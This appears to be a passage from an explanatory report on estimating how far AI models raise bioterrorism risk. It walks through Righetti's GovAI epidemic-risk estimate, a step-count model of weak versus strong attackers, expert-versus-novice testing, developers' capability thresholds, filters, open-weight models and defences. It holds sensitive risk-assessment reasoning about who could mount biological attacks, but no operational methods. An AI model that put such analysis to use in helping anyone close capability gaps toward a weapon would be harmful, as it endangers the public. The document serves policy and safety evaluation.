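Failed attempts would be more informative, since there are probably more of them, but many go undetected. The authorities didn't notice Aum's releases of supposed botulinum toxin in 1990. If police had never arrested the cult's members for the sarin attack, we might not know that it had tried to make biological weapons.

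## From gains to risk: how many people, how skilled, how much harm

Too few attacks are on record to show directly how much AI has raised the risk, so researchers have to estimate it from parts they can study separately. A trial supplies one part, the change in the chance of success. An estimate also needs the number of people who could attempt an attack, the share who would try, and the harm a success would do. For one group of people, the harm that a model adds in a year is

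$$\text{added harm} = N \times i \times \Delta p \times D$$

Here $N$ is the size of the group, $i$ is the share who try each year, $\Delta p$ is the absolute gain from the model and $D$ is the average harm from a success. The total is the sum over all groups. The formula assumes that the model changes neither the number of people who try nor the harm they do. If it changes either, the increase is the whole product with the model minus the whole product without it.

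### An estimate for one kind of attack

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) made a detailed estimate of this kind for GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy. It covers attacks in which one to five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

The estimate is of what would happen if future models passed two tests. The first is to raise by 10 percentage points, in a three-month laboratory trial, the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. The second is to help graduates write attack plans that national security judges score at 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored about 3.5 in RAND's early planning trial.

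The table gives Righetti's central estimates. Where two figures appear, the second applies if models pass both tests and developers add no safeguards. The last row multiplies the rows above it by a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.

| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number worldwide with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
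| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million of those who would try each year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| **Annual chance of an epidemic** | **0.12% → 0.24%** | **0.03% → 0.69%** | **0.01% → 0.21%** |

The last row adds up to a risk of about 0.16% a year without AI and 1.1% with it. Righetti ran simulations that drew each input from a range, and got 0.15% and 1.05%. The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the additional people are less likely to try.

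To estimate the harm, Righetti used the record of natural pandemics and assumed an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. The main result is a rise from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths a year. These figures are long-run averages, since nobody would die in most years but millions might in a rare one.

### Where the inputs come from

The group sizes are the most certain inputs, because the United States publishes good data on degrees and wealth, which Righetti scaled up to estimate worldwide numbers. Estimates of laboratory success are much less certain, because experts disagreed by several orders of magnitude. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with an unfamiliar virus.

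Laboratory success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti compared past terrorist plots with a survey of forecasters and, as a rough check, with data on diets and gym memberships. Of the would-be attackers who worked for one month, about a third would reach three months and 8% would reach a year. The median forecaster gave a graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after twelve. To make a large difference to the whole group, a model would therefore have to help people succeed within three to six months, before most give up.

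The share of people who would try is probably the weakest input. One database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of them seem to have had science or engineering degrees. The police may have kept other cases secret. Righetti estimates that between 0.003 and 0.3 per million graduates would try, a hundredfold range. Righetti gives biologists a higher figure because they are more aware of such weapons and more likely to expect success.

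The 20% chance of an epidemic combines guesses about whether any known virus could start one today, whether the attacker would choose such a virus, and whether it would spread despite efforts to contain it.

### How much the result can bear

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's estimate and gave their own. Their median was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, or from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. This lends Righetti's estimate some support, but the reviewers had read a draft containing it, which may have pulled their answers closer to Righetti's. Some of their individual ranges didn't overlap.

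Nearly half of the increase depends on an assumption that no trial has tested. Righetti doubled the number of graduates and other people who would try, because an attack would look more feasible with AI. Without that change, the table gives about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%. The assumption is reasonable, but it concerns people's motives, which a laboratory trial can't measure.

The report is also inconsistent about what share of the novices who managed the laboratory work would overcome the practical obstacles. The share is 50% in the text, 26% in the calculation and 33% in the summary. Using 50% in the calculation would make the annual chance with AI about 2%. One label also mistakenly describes the novices who overcome the obstacles as those who "would still be caught or stopped".

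The headline death figures are medians from the simulations, although the report calls them expected deaths. When a few simulations produce enormous losses, the mean is much higher than the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, the published ranges imply means about four times as high. The mean is a better guide to how much to spend on prevention, so the report may understate the case for safeguards if one accepts its inputs.

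Righetti's later laboratory trial with Active Site suggests that models from mid-2025 would have failed the first test. The upper limit of the estimated gain was 6.9 percentage points, below the required 10, although the trial lasted less than three months. In the internet-only group, 6.6% finished the core tasks, well above the 1% that Righetti assumes for graduates. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the trial gave participants a laboratory and simpler tasks. But if the true figure for graduates were 5%, the risk without AI would be almost twice as high, at about 0.3% a year.

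The estimate leaves out larger groups, governments, chemical weapons and weapons that don't spread from person to person. It is therefore of little use for judging the risk from a well-funded team with one gap in its expertise.

### How the number of steps changes the likely attacker

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a simpler model to ask whether the larger biological risk comes from the many people with few resources or the few with great power. They assumed that a harmful release requires several independent steps and that more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each. In their model, power is distributed according to a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

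According to *Who Should We Fear More*, a release would probably come from a powerful actor, even though there are many more weak ones. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that a strong actor has an 80% chance of completing each step while a weak one has a 20% chance. The strong actor is 4 times as likely as a weak one to complete one step and about 1,000 times as likely to complete five. A success at a five-step task is therefore about as likely to come from the strong actor as from all the weak ones together. If the task has six steps, a success is about 4 times as likely to come from the strong actor, but if it has three, it is about 16 times as likely to come from one of the weak ones.

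If a model reliably did three of the six steps for anyone, most of the danger would thus come from the weak actors rather than the strong one. A model that did only the easy steps would change much less, because the hardest step limits people most.

Montague (2023) describes Sandberg and Nelson as concluding that weak actors make up most of the danger, but their abstract supports that only for short chains of steps. This discrepancy is a good reason to check how many steps an estimate assumes before accepting its conclusion about who is dangerous.

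### Experts first, or novices in greater numbers?

Researchers who study AI and biology disagree about whom to test, and some think that trials with novices reveal a danger too late. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should be able to use a model's new ability long before beginners can. Developers who wait until a beginner succeeds in a trial may by then have released several models that help trained people. Aum Shinrikyo's biologists and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters also had scientific training.

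But novices far outnumber experts. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technical limits, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Suppose one person in a million wants to kill millions of people. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with biology doctorates.

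The earlier worked example, which also used invented numbers, gave an absolute gain of 2.2 percentage points for a novice and 34 for a skilled operator. If everyone with the intent made one attempt, the model would add about 6.7 successes among the novices and 0.07 among the biologists. The novices would add nearly 100 times as many successes as the biologists, even though the model helps each novice far less.

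This result would reverse if the novices' gain fell below about 0.02 percentage points, or one extra success for every 5,000 novices who tried. The biologists would then add more successes than the novices. No realistic trial could detect a gain that small, and Active Site's trial couldn't rule out one 300 times as large. A trial that finds no benefit for novices therefore can't show whether novices or experts add more to the risk.

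The novices' lead also depends on the assumption that both groups are equally likely to try. Righetti estimates that capable biologists are 30 times as likely to try as capable people without a science degree. Applying that ratio here would cut the lead from nearly 100-fold to about threefold. Even with equal intent, adding two steps to the chain, with the biologist ten times as likely to succeed at each, would make the two groups about equal.

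Experts might also do more harm when they succeed. If both groups had equal intent, the experts' attacks would have to be about 100 times as harmful to outweigh the larger number of novices. A gap that large is implausible if both groups release the same virus, but quite possible if novices can manage only a small poisoning while experts can start an epidemic. Righetti also considers a case in which AI helps people find a more dangerous virus. The average epidemic then kills 10 million people instead of 2.5 million, and the estimate rises to 52,000 deaths a year.

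### The people in between

The skilled operator in the worked example lacks specialist knowledge and is more like many engineers, laboratory technicians and science graduates than like a biologist with a doctorate.

Suppose there are 2 million such people in the United States and one in a million has the intent. With a gain of 34 points, the model would add about 0.7 successes among them, ten times as many as among the biologists. If the novices' gain were 0.2 points instead of 2.2, the model would also add slightly more successes in this middle group than among the novices.

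Righetti's figures show a similar pattern. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, but science and engineering graduates account for about two-thirds of the increase from AI. So experts may be the most dangerous group now, as some people warn, but the larger number of people with less expertise may add most to the danger later, as others warn.

Laboratory trials with technicians and graduates who have bench experience would be the most useful addition. They should give an earlier warning than trials with beginners, and their results would apply to many more people than those of trials with specialists. The case for testing experts first is weaker in cybersecurity, because operating an agent now takes so little skill.

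### Which operators developers' thresholds describe

AI developers set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Each threshold implies a particular kind of operator, so a model can fall below it and still be dangerous with a different kind. Companies revise the definitions fairly often. For example, *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* describes Anthropic's older CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 thresholds, but Anthropic now uses CB-1 and CB-2. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in this table follow their 2025 frameworks.

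| Threshold | Operator and harm it describes | Pairing it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training, known weapons | A trained scientist whom the model helps more than it helps a beginner |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Skilled teams, novel weapons | The same team making a known weapon |
| OpenAI High | Novices with basic relevant training, known threats | A specialist with one gap in their knowledge |
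| OpenAI Critical | An expert making a novel threat, or a model that needs no operator | An expert making a known threat |
| Google DeepMind uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources, severe expected harm | A well-funded group |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds concern beginners and known weapons, while their higher ones mostly concern experts and new weapons. A capable person who needs help with a known weapon can fall between the two. A model that passes the lower threshold probably helps that person too, and safeguards that block hazardous requests apply to everyone. The gap therefore matters most before a model passes the lower threshold, when it may already help a trained person but not a beginner.

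A model below the higher threshold can also give a team a lot of help, as Anthropic's judgment of Mythos 5 shows.

Google DeepMind's definition comes closest to the formula at the start of this section, because it is based on expected harm. It is also harder to apply, since someone has to estimate how many people would try to cause harm. Developers could keep the simpler thresholds and add one for people with practical experience who lack a particular piece of expertise.

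### Safeguards, downloadable models and defences

Safeguards reduce the number of people who get help. In Righetti's estimate, a filter that stopped everyone except the biologists would remove about 88% of the added risk. Real filters won't separate biologists from everyone else that precisely. Most refusals may go to people with little AI experience, as in the university security contest, and many of those people would have failed anyway. If so, counting blocked requests would overstate how much risk the filter removes.

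Open-weight models limit how long a company's safeguards can help, because users can remove the protections from them. Suppose the best open-weight models are seven months behind closed ones in biology, as they were in AISI's simulated cyberattack, and a closed model passes Righetti's two tests. Perfect safeguards on that closed model would then prevent about seven months of added risk, lowering the chance of an epidemic by roughly half a percentage point. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is still worth a great deal. But the added risk would return once open-weight models caught up, unless other defences had improved by then.

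Those defences can act on any part of the estimate. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, which makes the practical obstacles harder to overcome, although Righetti notes that government guidelines on screening weren't legally binding. Faster detection of outbreaks and better vaccines would reduce the deaths from a successful attack. Since the estimate multiplies its parts, halving any one of them halves the total. Defences would have to cut the other parts by a combined factor of about seven to bring the risk back to its level without AI. Three separate improvements could do this if each roughly halved the risk.

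Defenders can use the same models as attackers, for example to find and fix flaws in their own software before anyone attacks. A large company can do this continuously, but a small hospital may take weeks to install a fix, and a public fix can show attackers where the flaw was. The same model could therefore lower the risk for well-defended organisations while raising it for those that are slow to update.
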